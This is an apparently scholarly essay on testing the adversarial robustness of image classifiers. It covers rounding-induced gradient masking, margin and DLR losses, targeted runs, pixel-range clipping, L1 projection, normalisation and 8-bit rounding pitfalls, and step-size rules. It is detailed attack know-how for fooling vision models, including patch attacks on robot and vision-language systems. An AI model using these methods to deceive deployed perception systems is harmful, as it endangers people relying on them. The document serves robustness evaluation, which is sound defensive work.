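At a gap of about 17, P_1 rounds to exactly 1, so the term (P_1 − 1)∇S_1 becomes zero. The program then follows P_2∇S_2 alone, which points the wrong way for this pixel. By a gap of about 104, P_2 has rounded to zero, so the whole computed gradient is zero.

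Carlini and Wagner traced the apparent success of defensive distillation to this effect. Distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, then drops the division when the network is used. The network compensates by learning logits about T times larger. With T = 100, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. In the defence's original tests on MNIST, raising T from 1 to 5 cut the attacks' success rate from 91% to 24%. Carlini and Wagner got the old L-BFGS attack working again by computing its objective from the logits, and found that dividing the logits by T would also restore its gradients. The same division did not make the one-step FGSM attack work, and they could not explain why.

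### Dividing the logits by a constant

Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order, so it changes no prediction and cannot make a model more or less robust. If the measured robust accuracy changes, the measurement was wrong. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried this on a CIFAR-10 network that another group had published in 2019. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using an L∞ budget of 0.031 and dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in separate runs. For each run, they recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero.

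With undivided logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD had almost no effect. On the full test set it left robust accuracy at 78.94% with all three step sizes, with and without momentum, while AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing the logits restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, though the original experiment shows this improvement only in a graph. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) later tested the same model in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* and measured 79.12% with plain cross-entropy and 40.15% with rescaled logits, so about 39% of the test images had looked safe only because of rounding.

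Before every step, the rescaling in that test divides each image's logits by the current gap between the two highest, so the gap is always 1 when the program computes the loss. The program treats the divisor as a constant, so the division adds no gradient of its own. Yu and colleagues also derived the divisor that minimizes the worst-case rounding error. With two classes, their formula gives an ideal gap of about 1.28, and a gap of 1 achieves 97% of the best possible weight on the gradient. This may be why the refinement changed robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points on every model they tested.

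Rescaling the logits has revealed overestimated robustness in at least one other defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a training method that gives more weight to images near a class boundary. Models trained this way looked robust to ordinary PGD, but rescaling the logits inside the attack restored a usable gradient. The scaling is needed only while crafting the image, since the finished image also fools the original, unscaled model. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) still lists floating-point error among the root causes of overestimated robustness.

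### The margin loss and the ratio loss

The alternative is to skip the probabilities. The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner settled on after comparing seven objectives, uses the logits directly:

margin = max_{i≠y} S_i − S_y

The margin S_j − S_y, where y is the correct class and j is the strongest wrong class, is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right. Its gradient is ∇S_j − ∇S_y, with no probability factor. For the pixel in the table above, that gradient is −1 in every row.

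Carlini and Wagner's version of the objective is for targeted attacks, and it stops increasing once the target class leads by a chosen amount κ. With κ = 0, it goes flat as soon as the attack succeeds. A tester can raise κ or remove the limit to get images that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another difference of logits:

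DLR = −(S_y − max_{i≠y} S_i) / (S_(1) − S_(3))

S_(1) and S_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. For a correctly classified image, this loss lies between −1 and 0, and it reaches 0 when the highest wrong-class logit equals the correct-class logit. The next table shows how adding 10 to every logit or multiplying every logit by 10 affects the three losses. The first class is the correct one.

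| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.362 | −1 | −0.333 |
| 14, 13, 11, 10 (shifted) | 0.362 | −1 | −0.333 |
| 40, 30, 10, 0 (rescaled) | 0.000045 | −10 | −0.333 |

All three losses are unchanged by the shift, but only DLR is unchanged by the rescaling. With sign steps, this affects the margin loss less than it appears from the table, because multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies the gradient by 10 and leaves its signs the same. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle still cause trouble.

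Even without rounding errors, the image with the highest cross-entropy may not be adversarial, because cross-entropy can be higher for an image that the model classifies correctly than for one that it misclassifies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with a linear three-class model, two input values and an L2 budget of 0.8. The change (0, 0.8) maximises cross-entropy, but the model still classifies the result correctly. A change of the same length, about (0.57, 0.57), fools the model. An attacker who maximised cross-entropy perfectly would therefore report a failure. This cannot happen with the margin loss, because its maximum is positive whenever the feasible set contains an adversarial image.

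### Running the attack once per wrong class

The attack still has to reach that highest value. Suppose the attacker controls a single number δ between −1 and 1, and the two wrong classes trail the correct one as follows:

- S_1 − S_y = −1 + 0.5δ
- S_2 − S_y = −1 − 1.5δ

The margin loss is the larger of the two, so it is lowest at δ = 0 and rises on both sides. A run that starts to the right of 0 climbs to δ = 1, where the margin is −0.5 and the model is still right, while a run that starts to the left climbs to δ = −1, where the margin is +0.5 and the attack succeeds. At least one of two random starts therefore succeeds 75% of the time. A run that raises only S_2 − S_y moves left from any starting point and always succeeds.

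Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use a similar example to motivate an attack called MultiTargeted, which makes a separate run for each wrong class t, raising S_t − S_y. They prove that if the feasible set is convex and the logits are linear across it, one run per wrong class finds the best possible image. The box constraint and the usual norm budgets are convex. When the logits are linear, cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex functions, so they can have several separate peaks, but each difference of two logits is linear, so a run can't get stuck at a lower peak.

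Gowal and colleagues also attacked a million random linear classifiers with three classes, using two restarts. Where an attack was possible, ordinary PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% when the attacker could reach just one wrong class. MultiTargeted always succeeds in this setting. PGD's lower success rate is a problem for testers because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach.

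Deep networks are only roughly linear near an image, so the gains there are smaller. With the same number of gradient computations, MultiTargeted lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from 44.51% to 44.05%. On their MNIST model, which is much less linear, it was slightly less effective than ordinary PGD, leaving robust accuracy at 88.43% against 88.21%. More random restarts are a better use of computing time on a model like that. On ImageNet, ordinary PGD made one network look more robust than a variant of the same architecture, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes, rather than all 999, was enough to beat ordinary PGD on the ImageNet models.

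The DLR loss has a targeted version too:

DLR_t = −(S_y − S_t) / (S_(1) − ½(S_(3) + S_(4)))

Croce and Hein ran the targeted attack against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and compared it with five random restarts of the untargeted version. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models outside MNIST, with the biggest drop from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST it did worse on six of nine models, though never by more than 1.5 points. The targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one had five, but the extra runs probably explain little of the difference. On the CIFAR-10 models that Gowal and colleagues tested, a single run per wrong class beat hundreds of ordinary restarts.

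### Comparing the losses on 43 models

Croce and Hein also compared the untargeted losses on 43 published models trained to resist L∞ attacks. For each loss they ran seven versions of PGD with 100 steps and five restarts: three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum, and APGD, which adjusts its own step size. The margin loss's best result was up to 22 points worse than DLR's and never more than five points better.

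The two losses gave very different results on only a few models. DLR was ahead by 11, 14 and 22 points on three CIFAR-10 defences. On the last of these, it left 35.15% of the images unbroken, compared with 56.71% for the margin loss. The margin loss had its clearest lead, about 4.5 points, on the network from the rescaling experiment, and it led by less than a point on most of the ordinary adversarially trained models (those whose training included attacked images). DLR is therefore useful because it reduces the risk of a large failure on unusual models, even though it isn't the stronger loss on a typical one.

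The newer comparison by Yu and colleagues is consistent with these results. They ran 100 steps of PGD with momentum on 30 models, not including the three on which DLR had done so well. The margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on all 30. Plain cross-entropy beat the margin loss on 12, always by less than one point, but was 39 points worse on the network with the oversized logits. Cross-entropy with rescaled logits beat the margin loss on 29.

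Rescaling alone left 47.24% of the images correctly classified on one CIFAR-10 model in the same comparison, while AutoAttack left 39.76%. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeting closed most of a similar gap on another model trained by the same method, cutting the share of images that survived DLR from 50.26% to 41.74%. Rescaling fixes the gradient, but the attack can still climb towards a class it will never reach, so a tester needs both rescaling and targeting.

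### Matching the loss to the model

For an ordinary classifier with fixed outputs, the margin loss or rescaled cross-entropy is a sensible default, run once for each of the most likely wrong classes. DLR is worth adding when a defence changes the training loss or the scale of the logits, because the other losses can fail badly in those cases. It needs at least three classes, or four for its targeted version. With two classes, the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin loss point in exactly the same direction, so the margin loss is better only because rounding does not hurt it.

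Plain cross-entropy is the best choice against randomised defences, whose output varies from one run to the next. An image that only just fools such a model may fail on the next run, so it helps that cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on randomised models, and cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR in all of them, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. They averaged 20 gradients at each step, except on models whose randomness had little influence.

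When an attack aims for one particular wrong class, the targeted margin loss pushes down only the strongest other class at each step, so two other classes can alternate as the top prediction while the target never becomes the prediction. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) shows a run in which this happened with classes 8 and 9 when the target was class 7. On one defence, 226 of 512 images had some budget at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times. The paper's loss sums the margins by which other classes exceed the target, so the attack pushes all of those classes down at once. With this loss, APGD found 0.5% to 12.3% more targeted adversarial images on average, depending on the dataset and model. An attack that accepts any error doesn't need this loss, because at least one of the two alternating classes must be wrong.

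Combining losses often works better than picking one. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average, but that no single loss was reliable enough alone. Switching between cross-entropy and the margin loss within one run lowered robust accuracy by about one more point on average.

If a model's output has no usable gradient, changing the loss cannot create one. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests makes the classifier's output jump abruptly as the image changes. Attacks that followed the gradient of cross-entropy or DLR left more than 30% of its test images correctly classified. A random search that used no gradients left 20.44%, and a longer run on 500 images left 8.0%.

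## Keeping every pixel in its valid range

A step along the gradient can push a pixel out of its valid range, because the gradient does not account for the limits on pixel values. An attack can keep pixels in range by clipping them after each step, clipping them inside the objective, optimising a variable that always maps to valid pixels, or using an optimiser with built-in limits. All four methods produce valid images, but each can slow the attack down or stop it early.

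### Clipping after each step

The masked loop described earlier takes a step and then sets any value beyond a limit to that limit:

z ← clip(z + step, lo, hi)

Clipping after each step works well with plain sign steps, because each step depends only on the current image. Carlini and Wagner warn that it can work poorly with momentum and other complicated update rules. Clipping changes the image but not the optimiser's running total, which still reflects the full step.

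Suppose a pixel is already at 1.0, the gradient is +1 for ten steps, and the momentum rule is v ← 0.9v + g. The pixel cannot get any brighter, but v grows to about 6.5. If the gradient then changes to −1, v falls to 4.9, 3.4, 2.0 and 0.8 before it reaches −0.2, so the pixel stays at 1.0 for four steps after it should have started to darken. Momentum always causes some delay after a reversal, but here it built up while the pixel could not move.

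A simple fix is to set v to zero for any pixel that clipping has stopped. APGD avoids the problem by computing momentum from the difference between its last two images, which is zero for a pixel that has not moved.

Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2025), in *TACO*, tried to solve the same problem for Adam. They optimised a paint pattern that hides a truck from the object detector YOLOv8, and they limited Adam's update before applying it instead of clipping the pattern afterwards. The printed rule is

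u = clip(Δ, −T, 1 − T), then T ← T − ηu

where T is a pixel of the pattern, Δ is Adam's update and η is the learning rate. These limits would suit a rule that adds u, but this one subtracts it. Taken literally, the rule never lets a black pixel become brighter, and it can push that pixel below zero.

Changing the limits to T − 1 and T corrects the direction, but with the paper's learning rate of 0.006, a pixel could then cover at most 0.6% of the remaining distance to its limit in one step. Dividing those limits by η removes the slowdown but gives the same result as ordinary clipping after the step. Limiting the update leaves Adam's running totals unchanged, so it does not solve the momentum problem. The pattern still cut YOLOv8's average precision on the truck from 0.73 to 0.01, so the code may differ from the printed rule.

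### Clipping inside the objective

Another option is to let the stored values go anywhere and clip them only on their way into the model:

maximise L(f(clip(x + δ, 0, 1)), y)

The optimiser's running totals now match the stored values. But the clip function is flat outside the valid range, so a pixel beyond either limit has a gradient of exactly zero.

For example, a sign step of 0.04 takes a stored value from 0.98 to 1.02. The model receives 1.0 and the pixel's gradient becomes zero, so the pixel stays at 1.02 for the rest of the run, even if a darker value would later fool the model. With momentum, the pixel can move even further out after its gradient becomes zero.

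Getting stuck at a limit is often harmless, because a linear loss would put the pixel there anyway. It does harm when changes elsewhere in the image reverse the direction in which the pixel should move. Clipping the stored values after each update keeps pixels from getting stuck but brings back the momentum problem.

### Replacing each pixel with a tanh

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any real number into one between −1 and 1. Carlini and Wagner use it to write each pixel as

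x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimise w instead of x′. Every value of w gives a valid pixel, so the attack needs no clipping and can use any optimiser.

The drawback is that a pixel moves slowly near black or white, because the slope of x′ with respect to w, 2x′(1 − x′), shrinks towards zero there. The table shows how far the pixel moves when w increases by 0.1.

| Pixel value | Slope | Change in the pixel |
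| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.0018 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.00018 |

At this rate, a pixel at 0.999 needs 24 steps in the other direction to fall to 0.9. Plain gradient steps are even slower, because the small slope reduces both the gradient for w and the effect of each change in w. With the same image gradient, a pixel at 0.99 moves about 640 times less than a pixel at 0.5. Sign steps and Adam largely remove the first effect, which reduces the ratio to about 25.

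A pure black or white pixel corresponds to an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than ½ to avoid dividing by zero.

The same substitution can enforce an L∞ budget as well as the box:

x′ = lo + (hi − lo) · ½(tanh(w) + 1)

To freeze a pixel, the code sets both lo and hi to its original value.

### Using a solver with built-in limits

The oldest approach for deep networks is L-BFGS-B, the box-constrained solver that Szegedy's group used in 2013. At each iteration, the solver identifies the variables that belong at a limit, holds them there and uses its estimate of the curvature to move the others. Because the limits are included in calculating the step, they don't have to correct it afterwards. A tester can also enforce an L∞ budget by using lo and hi as the solver's limits for each pixel.

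The drawback is that the attack has to use this one algorithm. Its estimate of the curvature makes sense only if all the gradients it compares come from the same fairly smooth function, so the algorithm is a poor choice for a randomised model or for a patch that the attacker optimises on a different picture at every step.

### How the methods compared in 2016

Carlini and Wagner tested all 21 combinations of seven objectives with three ways of keeping pixels in the valid range, leaving out the built-in solver. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST instances and counted an attack as stronger if it changed the image less. Each attack minimised the size of the change plus the objective multiplied by a weight, c. They chose c by binary search over 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of Adam.

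The table gives the average L2 size of the change for a randomly chosen target class, with the success rate in brackets. The averages include only successful attacks, so a small average with a low success rate may mean that the attack worked only on the easy images.

| Objective | Clip after each step | Clip inside the objective | tanh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 4.11 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) |
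| Margin between probabilities | 15.06 (74%) | 8.99 (63%) | 3.22 (44%) |
| Raising the target's probability to 0.5 | 7.60 (71%) | 7.49 (71%) | 4.03 (55%) |
| Margin between logits | 3.41 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |

With the logit margin, the best objective, clipping inside the objective required changes about 20% larger than clipping after each step. The tanh method required changes within 2% of those from clipping after each step. For the hardest target classes, the size of the change was 5.89 for clipping after each step, 7.50 for clipping inside the objective and 6.03 for tanh. Carlini and Wagner chose tanh for their L2 attack, but their results do not show a clear advantage over clipping after each step.

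The momentum problem did no visible damage, even though the test used Adam. This may be because 10,000 steps leave plenty of time to recover from an outdated running total and to move pixels slowly away from black or white. An attack with 50 or 100 steps has much less time to do either, so the test is weak evidence about which method is best for a short run.

The choice of objective mattered more than the method of enforcing the box. Carlini and Wagner attribute part of this to the weight c. On the line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For cross-entropy, they measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial image. The attack needs a weight of about a million to move at all, but the gradient then grows by a factor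 of about 500,000, and the size of the change has almost no further influence on the attack. This explanation does not apply to PGD, which has a fixed budget and therefore no weight to choose.

### What recent patch attacks do

Clipping is still the usual choice for patches. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, attacked models that control robots from camera images. They updated a 50 × 50 pixel patch 10,000 times with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every value slightly at each step, and clipped the patch to between 0 and 1 after every update. On the most vulnerable system, the robot's success rate in simulated tasks fell from 92.4% to zero.

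At a learning rate of 0.0005, a pixel could cross its whole range about five times during the run. The shrinking alone would darken a pixel by about 5% over 10,000 updates, which a useful gradient can easily outweigh.

In *InfraPatch*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead clip inside the objective. They used Adam to place a grey patch over about 5% of an infrared-style picture, which caused models that describe such pictures to report a giraffe. The patch starts with the brightness of the picture underneath. Adam's first update is about as large as the learning rate, here 0.03, so a pixel that starts at 0.98 can leave the valid range on the first step and lose its gradient from the main loss.

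The attack's objective also includes a small penalty for differences between neighbouring patch pixels. If the code computes this penalty on the unclipped values, the penalty gives a pixel stranded outside the valid range some gradient and may pull it back. The attack succeeded on 86% to 100% of valid images across ten models, so any stranded pixels did not prevent it from working. Success rates this high are of little use for comparing the two kinds of clipping, because small inefficiencies don't show up when the target is easy.

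### One interval per pixel under L∞

The attack must stay within the norm budget as well as the valid pixel range. Under L∞ this adds no difficulty, because the two constraints together restrict each pixel to the single interval from lo to hi.

Clipping a pixel to the budget and to the valid range gives the same result in either order, because both ranges contain the original value. For example, if valid values run from 0 to 1, the original value is 0.9 and the budget is 0.4, then the budget allows 0.5 to 1.3, and both constraints together allow 0.5 to 1.0. A proposed value of 1.4 becomes 1.3 and then 1.0 if the code applies the budget first, or 1.0 immediately if it applies the valid range first. A proposed value of 0.3 becomes 0.5 either way.

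Clipping each pixel to its nearest allowed value gives the exact projection, which is the feasible image nearest to the proposed one. The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per pixel value, and under an L∞ constraint no pixel's limits depend on the others, so minimising each term separately minimises the whole sum.

### Why the order matters under L1

Under L1, all the pixels share one budget, ε. To project a point onto this budget, the code subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change, sets any change smaller than λ to zero, and chooses λ so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to ε.

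Suppose the original image has two pixels, (0.9, 0.5), the budget for the total change is 0.4, and the attack proposes (1.4, 0.8). The proposed changes are 0.5 and 0.3, a total of 0.8. Subtracting λ = 0.2 from each leaves 0.3 and 0.1, which gives (1.2, 0.6). Clipping to the box then gives (1.0, 0.6). The total change is only 0.2, half the budget, because the projection allocated 0.3 to a pixel that had room for only 0.1.

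The exact projection gives (1.0, 0.8). Pixel 1 moves by the 0.1 available to it and pixel 2 by its full 0.3, which uses the whole budget. Clipping and then projecting also gives the right answer here, but not always. The next table adds a second proposed point, (1.4, 1.0), for which all three methods give different results.

| Method | Result for (1.4, 0.8) | Budget used | Result for (1.4, 1.0) | Budget used |
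| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project, then clip | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.2 | (1.0, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| Clip, then project | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.4 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.4 |
| Exact projection | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.4 | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.4 |

For the second point, clipping first leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting λ = 0.1 from both then cancels the change to pixel 1. Clipping first always uses at least as much of the budget as the exact projection, but it can distribute it differently among the pixels.

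Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, worked out how to compute the exact projection efficiently. Let γᵢ be the room that pixel i has in the direction it wants to move, which is 1 − xᵢ for brightening and xᵢ for darkening. If u is the proposed point, pixel i moves in its chosen direction by

max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ))

and λ is the number that makes these moves add up to ε. If the moves already fit within the budget when λ is zero, λ stays at zero. For the second point in the table, λ = 0.2 gives moves of 0.1 and 0.3. Finding λ mainly requires sorting a list with two entries per pixel value, which takes about as long as the ordinary L1 projection.

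Two earlier L1 versions of PGD projected and then clipped. Croce and Hein proved that this order never uses more of the budget than the exact projection and, under fairly weak conditions, uses less. This makes parts of the feasible set hard for the attack to reach.

The loss is greatest when each step changes only a few pixels by a lot. In a simulation on random images, steps that changed fewer than 50 values ended far inside the budget, while the exact projection stayed at its edge. SLIDE, one of the earlier attacks, changes 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at each step.

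Croce and Hein tested older attacks and their own new one with each projection, on two CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 12. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost all cases, although the gains for the older attacks were small. On a model trained to resist L2 attacks, their complete attack left 27.1% of images correctly classified after 100 steps, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE. Only part of that difference comes from the projection, because the complete attack also adapts the step size and the number of values it changes.

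The box also changes the best step for a linear loss. Without a box, the attacker would use the entire L1 budget on the single value with the largest gradient. With a budget of 12 this is impossible, because no value can change by more than 1. The best step within the box moves values to their limits in order of gradient size, largest first, until the budget runs out. In Croce and Hein's simulation with this budget, the step changed about 25 values on average.

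If the gradient in the two-pixel example is (3, 2), the best image is (1.0, 0.8), with a linear gain of 0.9. Projecting and then clipping gives (1.0, 0.6), with a gain of 0.5.

The gap between clipping first and projecting exactly seems to be much smaller. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, combined an average budget of 4/255 per value with a separate cap on each pixel, usually near 12/255. They clipped to the caps and the pixel range, then projected onto the L1 budget. Their attack succeeded on 19.6% of CIFAR-10 images, 37.9% of CIFAR-100 images and 36.8% of ImageNet images, compared with 19.4%, 37.7% and 37.2% for the exact projection.

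That test is reassuring for budgets with tight caps. It is less informative about an ordinary L1 budget, where one pixel can go from black to white and the methods' results can differ more.

The order of projection and clipping can also matter under L2. Projecting onto an L2 budget shrinks all pixel changes by the same factor, so clipping afterwards can leave part of the budget unused. Croce and Hein say the valid pixel range has the most influence under L1, because the usual L1 budget is 12, compared with 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

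### Whether projection works against the attack

Lin and colleagues object to projection more broadly because the loss does not account for the clipping that follows. Its gradient may therefore keep pointing towards images outside the budget while the adversarial images within the budget lie in another direction.

With plain sign steps under L∞, a small enough clipped step raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. Clipping can shorten or cancel a pixel's movement, but it never makes the pixel move against its own gradient.

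A longer step can go wrong. Suppose the loss changes by

a + b + 20ab − 30b²

when two pixels change by a and b. Both gradients are 1 at the start, so a sign step of 0.04 raises both pixels and the loss increases by 0.064. If the first pixel is already at its limit, clipping sets a to zero, and the same step lowers the loss by 0.008. With a step of 0.02, the clipped move raises the loss by 0.008. Shorter steps solve the problem in this example, but they cannot help an attack that has reached a low peak from which every small feasible step leads down.

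Lin and colleagues propose letting the attack leave the budget temporarily. Their method, Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD), adds a penalty to the loss equal to the sum of the squared distances by which pixel values exceed their limits. The attack minimises

w · (misclassification loss) + (1 − w) · (penalty)

using Adam. The penalty's gradient grows with the overshoot, so it pulls back hardest on the pixels that are furthest out. At first the attack could settle on images with a few pixels far outside the limits and the rest inside. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues set a maximum overshoot and reduce it as the run proceeds. Whenever the image exceeds it, they halve w, which gives the penalty more weight. The attack counts as successful only if a rounded and clipped copy of the image fools the model.

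On average, CGD found 0.3% to 1.3% more targeted adversarial images than APGD with the same misclassification loss, and took 11% to 19% less time. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, it did better in 139 of 140 comparisons. The advantage was statistically significant in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and budget.

However, CGD also uses Adam and the size of the gradient, while APGD uses only its signs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the projection. Lin and colleagues also tuned the starting overshoot for each defence, and the best value ranged from 1.5ε to 8ε. APGD needs no such tuning. A gain of about one per cent is useful for a final evaluation but is not a reason to distrust every attack that clips.

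Croce and Hein's L1 attack uses a similar idea without a penalty. It uses three times the final budget for the first 30% of its steps, twice the final budget for the next 30%, and the final budget for the rest. Each time the budget shrinks, it projects the image onto the smaller set. The larger budgets help it find a good region, and in their tests this worked better than using the final budget from the start.

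### Normalised pixels

Many image models normalise pixel values between 0 and 1 by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. For models trained on ImageNet, the red channel usually has a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. A red value of 0 then becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229, about −2.118, and a red value of 1 becomes about 2.249. An attack that works on normalised values has to convert both the valid pixel range and the perturbation budget to the normalised scale.

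| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Valid range after normalisation | ε = 8/255 after normalisation | Pixel values left by wrongly clipping to [0, 1] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.118 to 2.249 | 0.137 | 0.485 to 0.714 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.036 to 2.429 | 0.140 | 0.456 to 0.680 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.804 to 2.640 | 0.139 | 0.406 to 0.631 |

Code that clips normalised values to [0, 1] can fail in opposite ways, depending on whether it applies that clip or the perturbation budget last. For example, a red value of 0.10 normalises to −1.681, and the budget allows values from −1.818 to −1.544, none of which lie in [0, 1].

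If the code clips to the box last, the value becomes 0, which corresponds to a red value of 0.485. This changes the pixel by 0.385, about twelve times the budget. The model may well misclassify the damaged image, and the tester will overestimate the attack's strength. If the code clips to the budget last, the value is always −1.544, whatever the gradient. The attack can never darken that pixel, so the tester will probably underestimate its strength.

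Forgetting to convert the budget to normalised units also weakens the attack, because a change of 8/255 in the normalised red channel is only about 1.8/255 in the original pixel values.

Papers can be ambiguous about the valid range. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which applies PGD to models that answer questions about pictures, gives it as [0, 1] "for normalised images". That is correct if normalising means dividing by 255, but wrong if it means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation.

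It is safest to make normalisation the first layer of the model. The attack then works on ordinary pixel values between 0 and 1, and the gradient passes through the normalisation automatically. Wu and colleagues do this for patches, which they store and clip between 0 and 1, then convert to the range from −1 to 1 that their model expects.

### Rounding to 256 levels

To save an attacked image in an ordinary file, the code multiplies each value by 255 and rounds it to the nearest whole number. Rounding changes each value by at most half a level, or about 0.002 on the original scale.

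Rounding to 8-bit pixels changes each value by at most 0.5/255 on a 0 to 1 scale. That is small compared with an attack budget of 8/255, but it can completely undo a smaller attack. If an attack changes all 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour image by 0.0019 each, the L2 size of the change is almost 1, yet every value rounds back to the original.

Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affects a one-step attack with ε = 0.1, but they could not ignore it for their own attacks, which make much smaller changes. On ImageNet, they could fool one network by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Rounding is especially likely to undo minimum-norm attacks, because they stop as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary.

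A sign-step attack needs no rounding if the original image comes from an 8-bit file and the step size and budget are both whole multiples of 1/255, because every intermediate image then uses only the 256 allowed levels. The one-level steps that Kurakin and colleagues used meet the step-size condition, as does a step of 2/255. A step of 0.01 does not, because it equals 2.55 levels. A random starting point must also use whole levels. Methods based on Adam or tanh usually produce values between levels from the first step.

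The budget should be a whole number of levels too. With ε = 0.03, or 7.65 levels, a pixel that starts at level 100 can rise to 107.65, which rounds to 108. That is a change of eight levels, which exceeds the budget. Lin and colleagues choose budgets that are multiples of 1/255, so that rounding cannot push a pixel past its limit.

They also noticed that some successful PGD images stopped working once rounded. At every iteration, their code makes a rounded copy of the current image, clips it to the budget and the pixel range, and runs the model on it. The attack stops if the copy succeeds and otherwise continues from the unrounded image. Rounding the working image itself would be risky, because it would undo any step shorter than half a level from a grid point. Checking the copy adds one forward pass per iteration.

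An adversarial image that stops working after rounding can often be repaired. Carlini and Wagner use a greedy search over the grid of valid images, changing one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed for their attacks. In an attack with a fixed budget, the search must also keep each change within the limits.

Saving the image can also change its pixel values. Some software converts to whole numbers by dropping the decimals by default, which turns 107.65 into 107 instead of 108 and darkens pixels by up to one level. Saving as JPEG changes the values further, while PNG preserves them exactly. To check the result, a tester can reload the saved image and run the model on it.

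## Choosing the starting point, step size and number of steps

An attack with a good objective and correct clipping can still fail if its pixel values don't change enough. A tester can check for this before running the attack by multiplying the step size by the number of steps.

### Reach

A sign step moves a pixel value by α, so T steps move it by at most αT. A value that starts at its original level must move ε to get to its perturbation limit. A random start can put the value at the opposite limit, and then it must move 2ε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 1/255, that takes 8 steps from the original image and 16 from the worst random start.

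Few values start in the worst place, so an attack with a reach between ε and 2ε loses only part of its strength. The loss is easy to work out if the gradient stays constant, the box constraint does not interfere and the random start is uniform between −ε and ε. Write r for the reach divided by ε, with r no greater than 2. A fraction r/2 of the values start close enough to get to their limits, and the others finish, on average, r/2 of the way from the original value to the limit. The attack therefore collects a share of

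r − r²/4

of the greatest possible linear gain. With a reach of exactly ε, this is 75%.

### Where the common rules come from

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) sets the step size to α = ε/T in the first line of its algorithm, where ε is the perturbation budget and T is the number of steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that, with this step size, an attack that starts from the original image can't move any pixel outside the budget. PGD needs clipping to the budget because it starts from a random point and leaves the step size free. Both kinds of attack still need clipping to the valid pixel range.

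Under this rule, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. In a ten-step run, a pixel whose gradient has the wrong sign twice ends at 0.6ε. This may matter less for the 2017 attack, which aims for images that also fool other models, but a tester who wants the worst case for one particular model has no reason to leave part of the budget unused.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one grey level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A pixel needs ε steps to reach its limit, so this allows 25% extra steps up to ε = 16 and four extra steps above that. At ε = 32, a pixel can move in the wrong direction only twice in 36 steps and still reach its limit.

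On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a step size of α = ε/4, with steps of 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. They took seven steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. These attacks started from random points, so a pixel might need to move as far as 2ε, which is 16 levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on MNIST. The seven-step attack can move a pixel at most 14 levels, and the 40-step attack at most 0.4.

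Testers usually credit the step-size rule α = 2.5ε/T to the same group, although the CIFAR-10 and MNIST settings above do not follow it. Under this rule, the steps add up to 2.5ε for any T, so a pixel can cross the whole range from −ε to +ε in four-fifths of the steps.

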